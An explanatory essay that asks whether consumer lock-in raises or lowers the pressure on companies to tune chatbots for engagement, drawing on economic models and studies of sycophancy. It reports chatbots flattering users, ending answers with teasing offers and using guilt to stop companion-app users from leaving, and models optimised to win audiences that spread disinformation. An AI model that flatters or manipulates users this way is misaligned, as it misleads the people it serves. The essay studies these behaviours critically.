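# Does consumer lock-in weaken or strengthen the pressure to tune chatbots for engagement?

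## What lock-in and engagement tuning mean for chatbots

A consumer chatbot is a program that answers people in ordinary language through a website or an app. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue a conversation. The company behind a chatbot decides much of its manner, including how warm it is, how readily it agrees and whether it ends its answers by offering more. It can be hard to tell from the outside which of these choices help users and which mostly bring them back.

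A company whose users are unlikely to leave might let its chatbot give unwelcome answers, because users won't leave over one blunt reply. Or it might exploit them, because they won't leave over a little manipulation either. Economists have long studied a similar question, mostly about prices. Many chatbot users pay nothing, though, so a company that exploits them will often make the conversation worse rather than raise a price.

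### The vocabulary

Lock-in means that people stay with a product even though a rival would now suit them as well or better. For example, someone who has used ChatGPT for two years might suspect that Claude would edit her essays better, but not switch. She stays because of a switching cost, which is whatever a user loses by changing provider, in money, effort, stored history or habit. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) traces such costs to an investment that a customer has made in one seller and would have to repeat with the next.

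These investments build up quickly in chatbots. Within a single year, ChatGPT gained better recall of details from past chats, a library that automatically keeps uploaded files, and connections to email, calendars and bank accounts, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Claude's memory is on by default for individual plans, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). A memory that makes leaving harder can also make the answers better, which is part of why lock-in is hard to judge from a list of features.

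Some people use a default, which is the product they get without choosing, such as an assistant that comes with a phone. Others multihome, which means they use or pay for more than one provider during the same period. For example, someone might pay for Claude to help with a novel and ask Gemini for recipes. She already knows how to use both, so she can move more of her use from one to the other with little effort, although each chat history stays with its provider.

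Companies track this through retention, the share of users or subscribers still there after a given time, and churn, the share who have left. If 1,000 people try a chatbot in January and 400 of them still use it in February, retention over the month is 40% and churn is 60%. Some of the 1,000 are marginal users, who are close enough to leaving that a small change in the product decides whether they stay. One example is a student who likes Gemini and ChatGPT equally and uses whichever was friendlier last week. If a company wins her with a more charming voice but no better help, it is business stealing, which means gaining use or customers by drawing them from a rival rather than by creating new value.

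Klemperer's account of switching costs has two phases. Sellers first compete hard for uncommitted customers with introductory offers and low prices, hoping to bind them, which economists call investing. Once customers are bound, sellers have market power over them and can exploit it, which economists call harvesting. Klemperer's example is a printer that is sold below cost but takes expensive ink. A chatbot company invests when it gives newcomers a generous free allowance, and harvests when it puts adverts in the chats of people with years of stored history or prolongs those chats. A cloying personality could be either investing or harvesting, since it may bind a newcomer or get a long-time user to spend more hours chatting.

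Engagement tuning means adjusting a chatbot's personality or replies so that people return more often or stay longer, beyond what benefits them. Benefit here means what a person would endorse on reflection as having been good for them, rather than what they click, rate highly or return to. A user who asks whether to confront her sister may rate a soothing answer highly and a month later regret following it. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers can measure some of this benefit through signs such as less regret, steady progress towards goals and more accurate beliefs over the following days or weeks.

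Sycophancy is the best-known way for a chatbot to please users without helping them. It is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user where an impartial adviser would not. Anderson and colleagues distinguish it from empathy. A chatbot can comfort a man after a quarrel with his wife without being sycophantic, but it is sycophantic if it assures him that he was right based only on his account.

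### How a company shapes a personality

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how ChatGPT is trained. Engineers start with a model that has learned to predict text and train it on examples of ideal replies written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, the training system scores them, and an update makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several reward signals, which measure whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits OpenAI's published rules of behaviour, and whether users like it. The model's personality emerges from these signals and the weight engineers give each, without anyone writing it down.

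Many of these signals begin with human ratings. Paid raters compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one, and training favours replies like the winners. Anderson and colleagues object that the rater judges a single session. A soothing reply can win without anyone checking months later whether its advice was good. Training then relies on whatever signal is plentiful and immediate, because evidence of whether the advice helped is sparse and arrives late.

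Ordinary users also supply ratings, by pressing a thumb or a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's use of these ratings on its own assistant. Only about one message in a thousand received a heart, but the team still preferred hearts to thumbs, partly because hearts were correlated with users staying. Among new users, a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of first-day replies that got a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in days 8 to 14, after controlling for first-day use. This is a correlation, and it may arise because happy users both press hearts and come back.

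The team then trained a second model to predict hearts and used its predictions as a reward. They tested three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight given to this reward, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights for helpfulness and safety were fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the 0.1 version received 9.7% more hearts than the version without the reward, and the 0.3 version received 28% more. Their average helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%, respectively. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone, and the extra hearts came mostly in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

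A company can also change the personality without retraining the chatbot, for example by filtering its replies. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tested this on Chai, an app for chatting with invented characters, in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. They trained a scoring model on signs of engagement in past chats and used it to reject low-scoring candidate replies before the user saw them. Conversation length rose by up to 70%, and retention rose by more than 30%.

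The other route is the system prompt, a text that the company places before every conversation and that most users never see. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that Claude's prompt supplies facts such as the date, encourages certain behaviours, and changes periodically. On 22 January 2026 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's system prompt to make its default manner more conversational. Prompts are quick to edit, but editing them doesn't change the trained model underneath. In 2025 OpenAI added an instruction to ChatGPT's prompt to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubted that this would have a deep effect, telling Goldman (2025) that a model might learn from it only to avoid obvious flattery.

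Before a new version reaches everyone, the company usually runs an A/B test. It gives the old version to one random group of users and the new version to another, then compares what the groups do. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a later paper on Chai's chatbots, gives a formula for the comparison:

r(t) = E_test(t) / E_control(t)

E(t) is the share of a group who are using the app around time t after they joined. A ratio above 1 means that the new version keeps more people. The paper cautions that retention may not match what a developer wants to know, but it then uses time spent per visiting user instead, which is hardly closer to measuring how much users benefit. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, found that the rate at which people came back daily or weekly had become an important yardstick at OpenAI by April 2025.

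Suppose a retention test gives 10,000 people a chatbot's old personality and 10,000 others the new one. A week later, 4,000 of the first group and 4,100 of the second are back. The new version gained a net 100 marginal users, people whose return depended on which version they got. People who would have come back either way count the same under both versions, whether the new one served them better or worse. A retention test therefore barely measures how a change affects locked-in users.

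### Where engagement and benefit agree, and where they part

Being useful and bringing users back often go together. Someone who gets a clear explanation of her blood test will probably bring the next one too. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) treats return visits as evidence of usefulness and adds that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. Distinguishing return visits from time spent is sensible for a tool that people use to complete tasks. But return visits alone don't show that a chatbot is useful, because people also come back to be admired. The flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew within days in April 2025 had done well on daily returns in its A/B test.

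Flattery is hard to catch partly because a little of it is pleasant. Adler told TechCrunch, in an interview that BusinessGhana (2025) republished, that what users like "in small doses, or on the margin" often grows into behaviour they dislike. Comparisons of two replies and thumbs-up ratings don't measure the accumulated effect on someone who brings every decision to the same chatbot for a year.

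Teasing follow-up offers appeal to users' curiosity rather than their vanity. In March 2026 MediaCat UK collected examples that ChatGPT users had posted. In one, ChatGPT ended its answer to a question about a shaggy haircut by mentioning "one very specific mistake" that stylists make, without saying what it was. An impartial adviser would have named the mistake. On 16 March OpenAI announced an update to its GPT-5.3 Instant model that cut such phrasing.

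The source of the teasers is less certain. *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, a post from the same month, reports a test of GPT-5 models without a system prompt, using a question that had often produced teasers on the ChatGPT website. No teasers appeared in 450 runs, and none appeared in 864 runs on other questions with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The teasers had also seemed to appear in several models at once and to disappear together. This suggests that they came from a change to the system prompt rather than from training, but the post's author inferred that change and could not say whether anyone at OpenAI had wanted the result.

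A chatbot can also discourage users from leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied six apps that offer friendship or romance more than information. GPT-4o played the user in 1,200 conversations and said goodbye after four exchanges. The apps answered 43% of these goodbyes with a manipulative tactic, such as guilt or a hint of something the user would miss. Harvard University's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a notice for a talk on the research, gives a lower share, over one-third. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies raised engagement after the goodbye by as much as fourteen times. Anger and curiosity drove the effect, not enjoyment. The replies also made people more inclined to quit the app, so a tactic that lengthens a session can still hurt retention.

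A chatbot tuned for approval would also differ from one tuned for time spent, and neither would necessarily be the most helpful. Meta's versions trained to earn hearts from users asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and said "bye" more often, because people tend to leave a heart at the end of a chat.

### Why a big market share is not lock-in

People who call a chatbot company's position secure often confuse four things: brand awareness, habit, other switching costs and market share. Brand awareness, or whether the company's name comes to mind, influences people choosing a chatbot for the first time but does little to hold someone with three assistants on her phone. Habit, or opening the same app without thinking, counts as a switching cost under the definition above, but two weeks with a rival may be enough to replace it. Other switching costs, such as two years of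 stored conversations, tend to grow with use. Market share shows only which chatbots people use now, not what it would take to make them switch.

Market concentration, the degree to which a few companies hold most of a market, doesn't measure how easily users can leave. One standard measure adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares. If one chatbot has 80% of users and two others have 10% each, the sum is 6,600. If five chatbots have 20% each, it is 2,000, and the market looks far more competitive. Yet users in the first market might have nothing stored and be able to leave in a minute, so the leader would keep its 80% only as long as people preferred it. In the second, each chatbot might hold years of its users' memories and files in a form that no rival can read. Klemperer describes how switching costs divide a market into separate groups even when the products are otherwise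 alike, with each seller concentrating on exploiting its own customers and making little effort to win anyone else's.

People disagree about how lock-in affects a chatbot's personality. One view is that it weakens the pressure to tune for engagement, because a company that doesn't have to fight for every return visit can offer a chatbot that disagrees with users and lets them leave. The opposite view is that lock-in strengthens the pressure, because companies can profit from exploiting captive users, and that prospect makes them try harder to hook new ones. A third view is that lock-in matters less than how the company earns its money and whether users can tell that they are being manipulated.

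## The view that lock-in weakens the pressure

A man shows a chatbot a weak plan to leave his job and open a bakery. If he can take the plan to a rival chatbot in ten seconds, the company has a commercial reason to let its chatbot praise it, because the rival chatbot might. If he is unlikely to leave, the company risks less by letting its chatbot tell him that the rent is too high.

People made similar arguments about websites before chatbots. *Mapping the Scholarship of Dark Pattern Regulation* (2024), a review of research on interfaces that trick their users, reports that scholars disagree about what causes them. Some blame the market power of a few platforms, which leaves users without good alternatives. Others blame fierce competition, in which a company that declines to exploit people's weaknesses is displaced by one that does.

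*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens to language models when developers optimise them to win over simulated audiences. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. In sales, a 6.3% gain came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. But a monopolist that optimised its model for sales would presumably get much the same result. Anyone arguing that lock-in weakens the pressure must also explain why companies with close rivals would optimise their models this way more than companies without them.

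### Competing for a fixed amount of attention

Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, a working paper that *Management Science* published the following year, offer such a reason. In their model, platforms give their services away and earn money in proportion to the attention they get, as they would from advertising. Each platform first chooses how addictive to be. A single user sees these choices, decides which platforms to join, and then divides her attention among them. With two platforms, her payoff is

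u(a₁, d₁) + u(a₂, d₂) − C(a₁ + a₂)

Here a is the attention she gives a platform, d is its addictiveness, u is the value she gets from it, and C is what she loses by spending the time. Her total attention cannot exceed A.

Addictiveness lowers the value of any given amount of use but raises the value of using the platform a little longer. This can happen through habit. Suppose an app gets a user so accustomed to compliments that she needs twenty minutes with it to cheer up, when ten used to be enough. The app is now worth less to her, but stopping after ten minutes is harder. In the example that Ichihashi and Kim plot, the value of the service is u = 1 − e^−(a−d), where a is the attention she gives it and d is the amount she must give before she gets any net value. At a = 1, raising d from 0 to 0.3 cuts the value of the service from 0.63 to 0.50, while the rate at which further attention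 adds value rises from 0.37 to 0.50.

A platform therefore faces a trade-off, because addictiveness makes people less willing to join but keeps them longer once they join. When platforms compete, each one raises its addictiveness until the user would be just as well off dropping it.

Suppose a user has half an hour a day for all such services and would happily spend it on one good one. A platform without rivals already gets the whole half hour, so it gains nothing from becoming more addictive. If there are two platforms, each can take a few minutes from the other by becoming slightly more addictive, without driving her away. When both do this, she still spends half an hour in total, but both services are worse. This is business stealing, and a legal limit on her daily use would not eliminate it, because the platforms would still compete for shares of the permitted time.

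Solving the plotted example, in which attention costs 0.5 per unit, gives the following figures for a tight cap and a looser one.

| | One platform | Two rivals | Two platforms, one owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addictiveness, A = 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Value to the user, A = 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Addictiveness, A = 1 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Value to the user, A = 1 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.29 |

The arrival of a rival leaves the user worse off under the tight cap but better off under the looser one. Under the looser cap, a lone platform can lengthen her use by becoming more addictive, and it does so until the service is worth nothing to her on balance. A competitor limits this because she can drop a bad service and spend the time on the other one.

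In the last column, one company owns both platforms, so competition disappears but both services remain. The owner has no reason to shift the user's time from one platform to the other, and at both caps she spends all her attention even without addictive features. Ichihashi and Kim prove that joint ownership is better for the user when attention is scarce enough, and that competition is at least as good when attention is plentiful enough. Under a further technical condition, joint ownership is also better at any finite cap once there are enough platforms. In *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026), platforms cannot choose to be addictive and pick whichever AI models win them the most users, but adding platforms or models still does not necessarily improve users' welfare.

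A lone platform's low addictiveness depends partly on a tie-breaking assumption. With the tight cap, the platform neither gains nor loses by being addictive, as long as the user still joins. Ichihashi and Kim assume that it does what is best for her. If it instead did what is worst for her, competition would help her even when attention was scarce. They drop the assumption in a version where addictiveness costs money to build. If that cost is high enough, competing platforms are more addictive than jointly owned ones however much attention the user has. The competing platforms would also earn more if they all agreed to a limit.

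Chatbot companies probably face a similar cost. Withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o must have cost OpenAI something. But editing a system prompt costs very little, so a company that is indifferent to a few teasing follow-up offers has little reason to remove them.

### How well the model fits a chatbot used for tasks

Fixed total attention describes someone who uses a chatbot for tasks fairly well. She has a set number of letters to write and spreadsheets to fix each week, and a friendlier chatbot doesn't give her more of them. To get more of her time, a company has to take tasks from a rival. Ichihashi and Kim suggest a similar reading of the cap, as a measure of how little addictive features can lengthen total use. Companionship and role-play can expand to fill an evening, so the model's pessimistic result about a lone platform is more relevant to them.

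The assumption that a company profits from every extra minute of use fits task chatbots much less well. A subscriber pays the same whether she sends ten messages or a thousand, while the company pays for the computing power behind each reply. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (2026) describes a subscriber who wants help with a proof. She stops once she accepts the answer, and she may cancel if the chatbot fails on several theorems. Longer sessions mostly add to the company's costs. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, addictiveness falls to zero when platforms charge a flat price and earn nothing from attention, whether or not they face competition. Their argument against competition therefore applies to free chatbots with adverts, and to subscriptions only to the extent that heavier use persuades people to start or keep paying.

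The user in the model can also join several platforms. If she could join only one, competition would drive addictiveness to zero, because each platform would have to win all her business when she chose. All the harm from business stealing comes through people who use more than one platform, which is easy to do with chatbots.

Finally, in Ichihashi and Kim's model, the user sees how addictive each platform is before she joins. They say the model suits people who know they are susceptible and might stay away for that reason. This assumption is doubtful for flattery, which people can easily mistake for a fair opinion. A user who doesn't expect flattery won't avoid a platform because of it, which weakens the model's support for the claim that competition protects her. That helps the case that lock-in weakens the pressure a little, but a lone company could also flatter her without scaring her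 off.

### From monopoly to lock-in

This model has no lock-in, because the user joins and drops platforms freely. "Less competition" in the model means fewer platforms or a common owner. A market with three chatbots whose users rarely switch is different, so anyone who uses the model to argue that lock-in weakens the pressure has to explain why that market would behave like a monopoly.

The best explanation follows from Klemperer's point that switching costs divide a market, so that each company becomes a monopolist over its own users. If a rival's chatbot can't draw tasks away from ChatGPT by being more charming, OpenAI doesn't need charm to keep them, and it can't use charm to win the rival's tasks either. In the example with the tight cap, a user who gave all her attention to one platform would get 0.14, compared with 0.11 from two platforms that competed for her.

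Lock-in can weaken the pressure to tune chatbots for engagement only if it keeps people using the same chatbot from day to day, not just having an account. Someone with two years of conversations stored in ChatGPT may never delete them but still choose each morning which assistant to ask, and companies will keep competing for that choice. Her stored conversations give her a reason to choose ChatGPT only for questions where they matter, such as those about a continuing medical problem.

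Switching costs also have an effect that monopoly lacks. In the model, even a lone platform has to leave the user no worse off than if she had never joined. With a switching cost, it can leave her worse off than that and still keep her. In the same example, if the switching cost is 0.1 and she has plenty of attention, the platform can raise its addictiveness from 0.31 to 0.51 before she leaves. With the tight cap, it has no reason to, since it already has all her time. So the monopoly result plausibly extends to lock-in where tuning can't increase a person's total use, but where it can, a switching cost gives the company more room to exploit her.

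*Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) models a case closer to lock-in, in which a dominant social media platform faces a new entrant. At any given share of harmful but engaging content, every user gets more out of the dominant platform, because it has more data and a larger user base. Some users take the harm into account when they choose a platform, and others ignore it. Users as a whole are strictly better off in an outcome where everyone stays with the dominant platform than in any outcome where some join the entrant.

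This happens because the people who leave tend to be the ones who notice the harm. The dominant platform is left with people who don't notice, so it shows them as much harmful content as it can. The people who left have no decent alternative to the entrant, so the entrant can worsen its own service until it is barely worth using. When the dominant platform's advantage is strong and a moderate share of users notice the harm, users are better off under a pure monopoly than with a rival present. The rival makes the people who notice harder to keep, so the dominant platform mostly gives up on them.

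If everyone who dislikes a chatbot's flattery leaves for a competitor whose chatbot flatters less, the company they left gets fewer complaints and has less reason to limit the flattery.

But in the good outcome, where everyone stays, the threat of users leaving restrains the dominant platform. It limits harmful content just enough that users get the same value as they would from an entrant with no harmful content. If its advantage grows, it shows more harmful content and keeps the gain. Banchio and colleagues treat the advantage as a better service, which at least gives users something. If it were a switching cost instead, the platform could give users less value than the entrant offers, by the amount of that cost. And if very few users notice the harm, the dominant platform shows the maximum amount of harmful content with or without a rival.

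### The company that expects to keep its users

The other argument that lock-in weakens the pressure is that it gives companies more reason to care about long-term trust. Flattering a user benefits a company immediately, while any loss of trust comes later. A company that expects the user to leave within months has little reason to care about that later loss, but one that expects to keep her for years will bear most of it.

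Suppose that flattering a user earns a company an extra $1 this month but reduces what it earns from her by 5 cents in every later month that she stays. If 60% of users remain from one month to the next, the company can expect 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 later months from her, and flattery costs it about 8 cents. If 98% remain, it can expect 49 later months, and the cost is $2.45. Flattering her therefore makes money at the lower retention rate and loses money at the higher one. Google has studied this kind of trade-off with search adverts, and Facebook has studied it with notifications.

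The obvious objection is that although lock-in lengthens the period over which a company loses money from lost trust, it also shrinks the loss each month. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (2022) points out that a platform with a large user base can stay ahead without fully catering to its users. In the example, the company loses 5 cents a month because a user who trusts the chatbot less uses it less or drops her paid plan. If she has nowhere else to go, the loss might be 1 cent a month. Over 49 months that comes to 49 cents, which makes flattery profitable again.

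Defenders can reply that people who never leave can still pull back. They can cancel a subscription but keep using the free version, or stop asking about anything important. This reply is reasonable, but strongest for users who are loyal but not stuck.

Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024) study both effects formally in *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement*. In their model, an app picks what to show at each visit. Each choice brings in some revenue and raises or lowers the user's satisfaction, which determines how likely she is to keep using the app. They prove that if a user's lifetime value is high enough, the app's best policy can't leave her below a given level of satisfaction for more than a small fraction of visits. The less her return depends on her satisfaction, the higher that lifetime value must be.

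Two other results in the same paper support the objection. First, when a user is already about as likely to return as she could be, the app loses almost nothing by showing her whatever earns the most at the next visit. Someone who opens the same chatbot every morning out of habit may be close to that point. Second, if people who drift away come back easily, a patient app can wait for them, so patience doesn't always make it try harder to please.

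Security against losing users may still help a company find out what is good for them. *Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) models two firms that learn from the users they serve. A firm can always do what currently looks best, or it can sometimes try something that may be worse today in order to learn. In the main theoretical model, when every user picks the firm that currently looks better, the firms stop experimenting and users end up badly served. If a small share of users choose at random instead, better learning becomes worthwhile for the firms. In simulations, users also did better when one firm had a head start than when both entered together.

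A chatbot company with loyal users could likewise try a blunter personality for six months and see whether people made better decisions. But it would have to measure those decisions, because if it measured hearts instead, it would use the same freedom to learn how to earn more hearts. Aridor and colleagues also find that too little competition discourages better learning, as too much does, so their result supports some security from competition, but not complete security.

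*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models a service like ChatGPT that decides whether to include an advert in each free reply. Ad-free replies make people more likely to stay and eventually subscribe. The more weight the company gives to the future, the fewer adverts it shows, as the patience argument predicts. But stronger competition also leads it to show fewer, because annoyed users can go elsewhere. This counts against the idea that companies need security before they will show restraint, but the result assumes that rivals increase the long-run advantage of ad-free replies. The model also doesn't show how the company would treat people once they were locked in, because in the main version subscribers never leave and always get ad-free replies.

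Competition's effect on adverts may be a poor guide to its effect on flattery. People notice and dislike adverts, so a rival can win users by showing fewer of them, whereas more flattery can attract users because many people like it, at least at first.

Calvano and colleagues also work through a case in which Instagram's competitors become more addictive. At first, a user with a healthy interest in Instagram opens it on 60% of days. Instagram could give up some revenue early on to get her addicted, which would raise this to 90%, but its total payoff would be slightly lower, at 12.1 against 12.4 for leaving her as she is. Then the rivals become addictive, and each day she spends away from Instagram halves her chance of coming back the next day. Getting her addicted now gives Instagram the higher payoff, 10.7 against 9.4.

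The authors describe this as Instagram showing fewer adverts to compete for the user. Although that sounds good for her, the same change moves her into the group that the example labels addicted, and she ends up on Instagram more than 80% of days. In the model, anything that raises her chance of returning counts as satisfaction, so removing adverts can't be distinguished from adding flattery. A chatbot company could do either in response to a rival that had started to flatter its users.

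## The view that lock-in strengthens the pressure

If the man planning a bakery is unlikely to leave, a company risks little by being honest with him or by wasting his evenings. It may waste them if the time he spends with the chatbot makes money. If he will be valuable once he has settled in, the company also has a reason to compete for him beforehand, perhaps with a chatbot that praises his plan in the first week.

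A company is harvesting when it wastes the evenings of a user who is already settled, and investing when it tries to win a new user by having the chatbot praise his plan. Critics of large platforms mostly worry about harvesting, but investing may be the more serious problem for chatbots, because what attracts a newcomer can itself be bad for him.

### Users who cannot easily leave

*Addictive Technology and Its Implications for Antitrust Enforcement* (Rosenquist, Scott Morton and Weinstein, 2022) describes harvesting on social media. It starts with a puzzle in antitrust law, which protects competition. An economist would expect a cigarette monopolist to raise its price and sell less, so people might smoke less and live longer. By that reasoning, a monopoly over an addictive product could do some good.

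Social media is different because users pay nothing and advertisers pay for their attention. A dominant platform can charge advertisers more. It can't get more out of users by raising a price, but it can show them more adverts and make the service harder to put down. Use then goes up while users get worse off, and anyone who would prefer a less harmful service has few alternatives. For this reason, Rosenquist and colleagues want courts to stop treating higher use as evidence that customers have benefited.

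People who hold this view expect more competition to help, because at least one rival might try to attract customers with a safer service. That company could publish measurements of how addictive its service is or advertise to parents, and independent testers could rate such services as they rate washing machines.

This hope is in tension with another part of their argument. They say that users can't see a platform's true quality, so platforms compete on how good the service seems, and that any business funded by adverts earns most by encouraging compulsive use. A platform with ten rivals has that motive too, and in Ichihashi and Kim's model rivals can even strengthen it. Under a monopoly, a user who notices the harm also has nowhere else to go. The argument is therefore strongest for harms that people eventually recognise, such as evenings lost to a chatbot that kept prompting them to continue,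 and weak for bad advice that still seems sound.

Rosenquist and colleagues are also writing about a shortage of rivals rather than the difficulty of switching to existing ones. But switching costs have a similar effect, because a company can let its service get worse without losing users until a rival's is better by enough to make switching worthwhile.

The writer Cory Doctorow coined the popular term for this kind of decline, enshittification. His *No One Is the Enshittifier of Their Own Story* (2024) describes how companies treat users well at first, lock them in, and then treat them badly to benefit business customers. An earlier essay on his website Pluralistic, *Tiktok's enshittification*, also describes a last stage, in which the company treats business customers badly too and keeps the gains for its shareholders.

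In that essay, Doctorow gives two reasons the pattern recurs. Platforms can easily change who benefits from the service, and the harder it is to leave, the more bad treatment users will put up with. He cites Twitter, which blocked independent apps and suspended people for listing their accounts on a rival network. On Facebook, people kept each other from leaving, because leaving meant persuading everyone they cared about to move together.

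Chatbots are at least as easy to change as the platforms Doctorow describes, since a company can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon. But users can leave ChatGPT without persuading their friends to leave too. His account therefore applies to chatbots only to the extent that each user would lose something of their own by leaving.

He also argues that harvesting has a limit, because even the most locked-in users will leave if a company worsens its service too much. He thinks companies find it hard to stay within that limit because individual managers and shareholders want quick returns. This is plausible, but his evidence is a series of cases he chose because they went badly.

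A company can harvest a user who won't leave by raising her subscription price, answering her with a cheaper model, adding adverts or stretching out the conversation. Only the last is engagement tuning, and a cheaper model might shorten her chats. Lock-in affects how much a company can take from her, but the form this takes depends on how the company earns its money.

### Paying for customers in advance

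*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a survey of economic work on switching costs, contains the standard analysis of investing. Its basic example has two periods and two identical sellers who can't commit to future prices.

Suppose two companies sell equally good chatbots, and serving a customer costs either company $10 a year. Once a customer has used one chatbot for a year, switching would cost her $4. In the second year, the company she chose can charge her just under $14, because its rival can't charge less than $10 without losing money and she would lose another $4 by switching. The company therefore makes about $4 of profit from her in the second year. Both companies know this in the first year, so they undercut each other until the price reaches $6.

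She pays $6 and then $14, $20 in total, the same as she would have paid without any switching cost. The companies make no profit over the two years. This holds even if she doesn't foresee the markup, because competition for new customers still lowers the first-year price by $4.

Companies can therefore compete fiercely for new customers but only weakly for those already locked in. In the first year, they fight over everything she will spend in both years. In the second, the rival doesn't seriously try to win her. In a market with many customers, both happen at once. If 90 of every 100 users are settled and 10 are new, companies will offer generous trials and constant launches, nearly all aimed at the 10. Farrell and Klemperer warn against drawing conclusions from either price alone, since the later high price may only make up for the early low one.

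They also explain why the outcome is usually worse than in the example. Companies may spend the expected profit on marketing instead of passing it on to customers. Very low opening prices can attract people who take the offer and leave. And a seller can exploit customers through low quality as well as high prices. Even if the company had promised to charge $10 in both years, it could still make the second year's service worth $4 less. A promise about price is fairly easy to check, but it is hard to imagine a contract that limits how readily a chatbot agrees with its user.

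### Flattery in place of a discount

Companies that offer free chatbots can't compete by cutting the price. In the example, if serving the customer cost nothing, competition would push the opening price down to minus $4, so the companies would be paying her $4 to join. A company that did this would soon attract many people who wanted only the money. Companies therefore have to attract new customers some other way, and a warm or flattering personality is one option.

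Suppose two free chatbots compete for a new user over two years, and each earns $1 from adverts in any year she uses it. Giving a chatbot a flattering personality would cost its company $1 in complaints and bad press, but would raise its chance of winning her by 30 percentage points, from 50% to 80% if the rival doesn't flatter, or from 20% to 50% if it does.

If she chooses again each year, winning her now is worth $1. Flattery costs a company $1 and raises its expected earnings by 30 cents, so neither company flatters. If instead whichever company wins her will keep her, and can earn $5 from her in the second year by filling her chats with adverts, winning her now is worth $6. Flattery then raises expected earnings by $1.80, so both companies flatter. Each still has a 50% chance of winning her, so neither gains anything from the $1 it spent, and she gets a year of flattery followed by a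 year of adverts.

In the example with prices, the customer got her $4 back in advance as a discount. Here she gets nothing back, unless flattery counts as a benefit. If the companies had instead competed by offering better answers or a larger free allowance, lock-in would have benefited her for at least one year.

If flattery were free and always won users, companies would flatter with or without lock-in. Lock-in makes a difference when flattery costs enough that only a more valuable customer justifies it. The $1 cost is invented, but OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o, which suggests that the real cost isn't zero.

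### Attachment as a switching cost

A chatbot's personality can both attract customers and keep them, whereas a discount only attracts them. Someone who has grown fond of a chatbot's humour, or of the way it asks about her mother, would lose that by switching to a rival, even one that does every task she needs better.

Farrell and Klemperer allow for psychological switching costs of this kind. They cite research from the 1950s in which people came to prefer products they had already chosen or been given, which spared them the discomfort of doubting their choice. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2006), in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?*, also treat brand loyalty as a switching cost and measured it for refrigerated orange juice and margarine. A shopper who always buys one brand may simply like it best, so they separated taste from loyalty using households' purchases over a long period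 in which prices varied a lot. For example, someone who tries a margarine because it is on offer and keeps buying it at full price may be showing loyalty. The researchers estimated the cost of switching brands as equivalent to 15 to 60% of the product's price.

If people can become this attached to margarine, they can very likely become attached to a chatbot that remembers their birthday. But taste and attachment are at least as hard to separate for chatbots as for margarine. A man who stays with Claude because he enjoys its jokes may be choosing the product he likes best, which isn't lock-in. He is locked in if he would enjoy a rival as much after a month of using it but stays because leaving feels disloyal.

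Attachment also has to be maintained, whereas a company can end a discount once the customer has settled in. If the company removes the personality she is fond of, she has less reason to stay. If she stays because of the flattery, the company has to keep flattering her even while it profits from her lock-in, so engagement tuning has no natural end. In the example above, the flattery could stop after the first year because something else kept the customer there.

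This makes a warm personality unusually attractive to a company. Farrell and Klemperer write that a seller would like its product to be hard to switch away from but easy to switch to. They give the example of Gillette and its rivals, which tried to make blades that fitted one another's razors and razors that took only their own blades. A friendly chatbot has a similar advantage without any engineering, because new users can easily start talking to it and then become attached enough that they find it hard to give up.

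Attachment also limits the company, because users who are fond of the chatbot personality they first got used to will object to changes, including harmful ones. If the chatbot was blunt and honest, they may be reluctant to see it become flattering.

### Whether new users restrain the company

A company that treats its established users badly may put off the new users who keep arriving. If everyone gets the same chatbot, the company can't exploit someone who has used it for three years without treating someone in her first week the same way.

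Farrell and Klemperer write the trade-off as

V(t) = π(t) + δV(t+1)

V(t) is what the company is worth now, π(t) is its current profit, and δ is how much it values a dollar next period compared with a dollar today. V(t+1) is its value next period, which depends on how many customers it has now. Harvesting raises π(t) but leaves the company with fewer customers, which lowers V(t+1). A company that charges everyone the same price often sets it between the price that would best exploit old customers and the one that would best attract new ones. In a fast-growing market it charges less, because future customers are worth more. The number of chatbot users has grown quickly, which should favour restraint.

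By the same formula, restraint weakens if δ, the weight the company gives to future profits, falls, because the company then exploits its locked-in customers sooner. Farrell and Klemperer describe a study by Chevalier and Scharfstein, which found that the most financially strained American supermarket chains raised their prices relative to other chains during recessions. A chatbot company that needs cash this year may similarly care less about who signs up next year.

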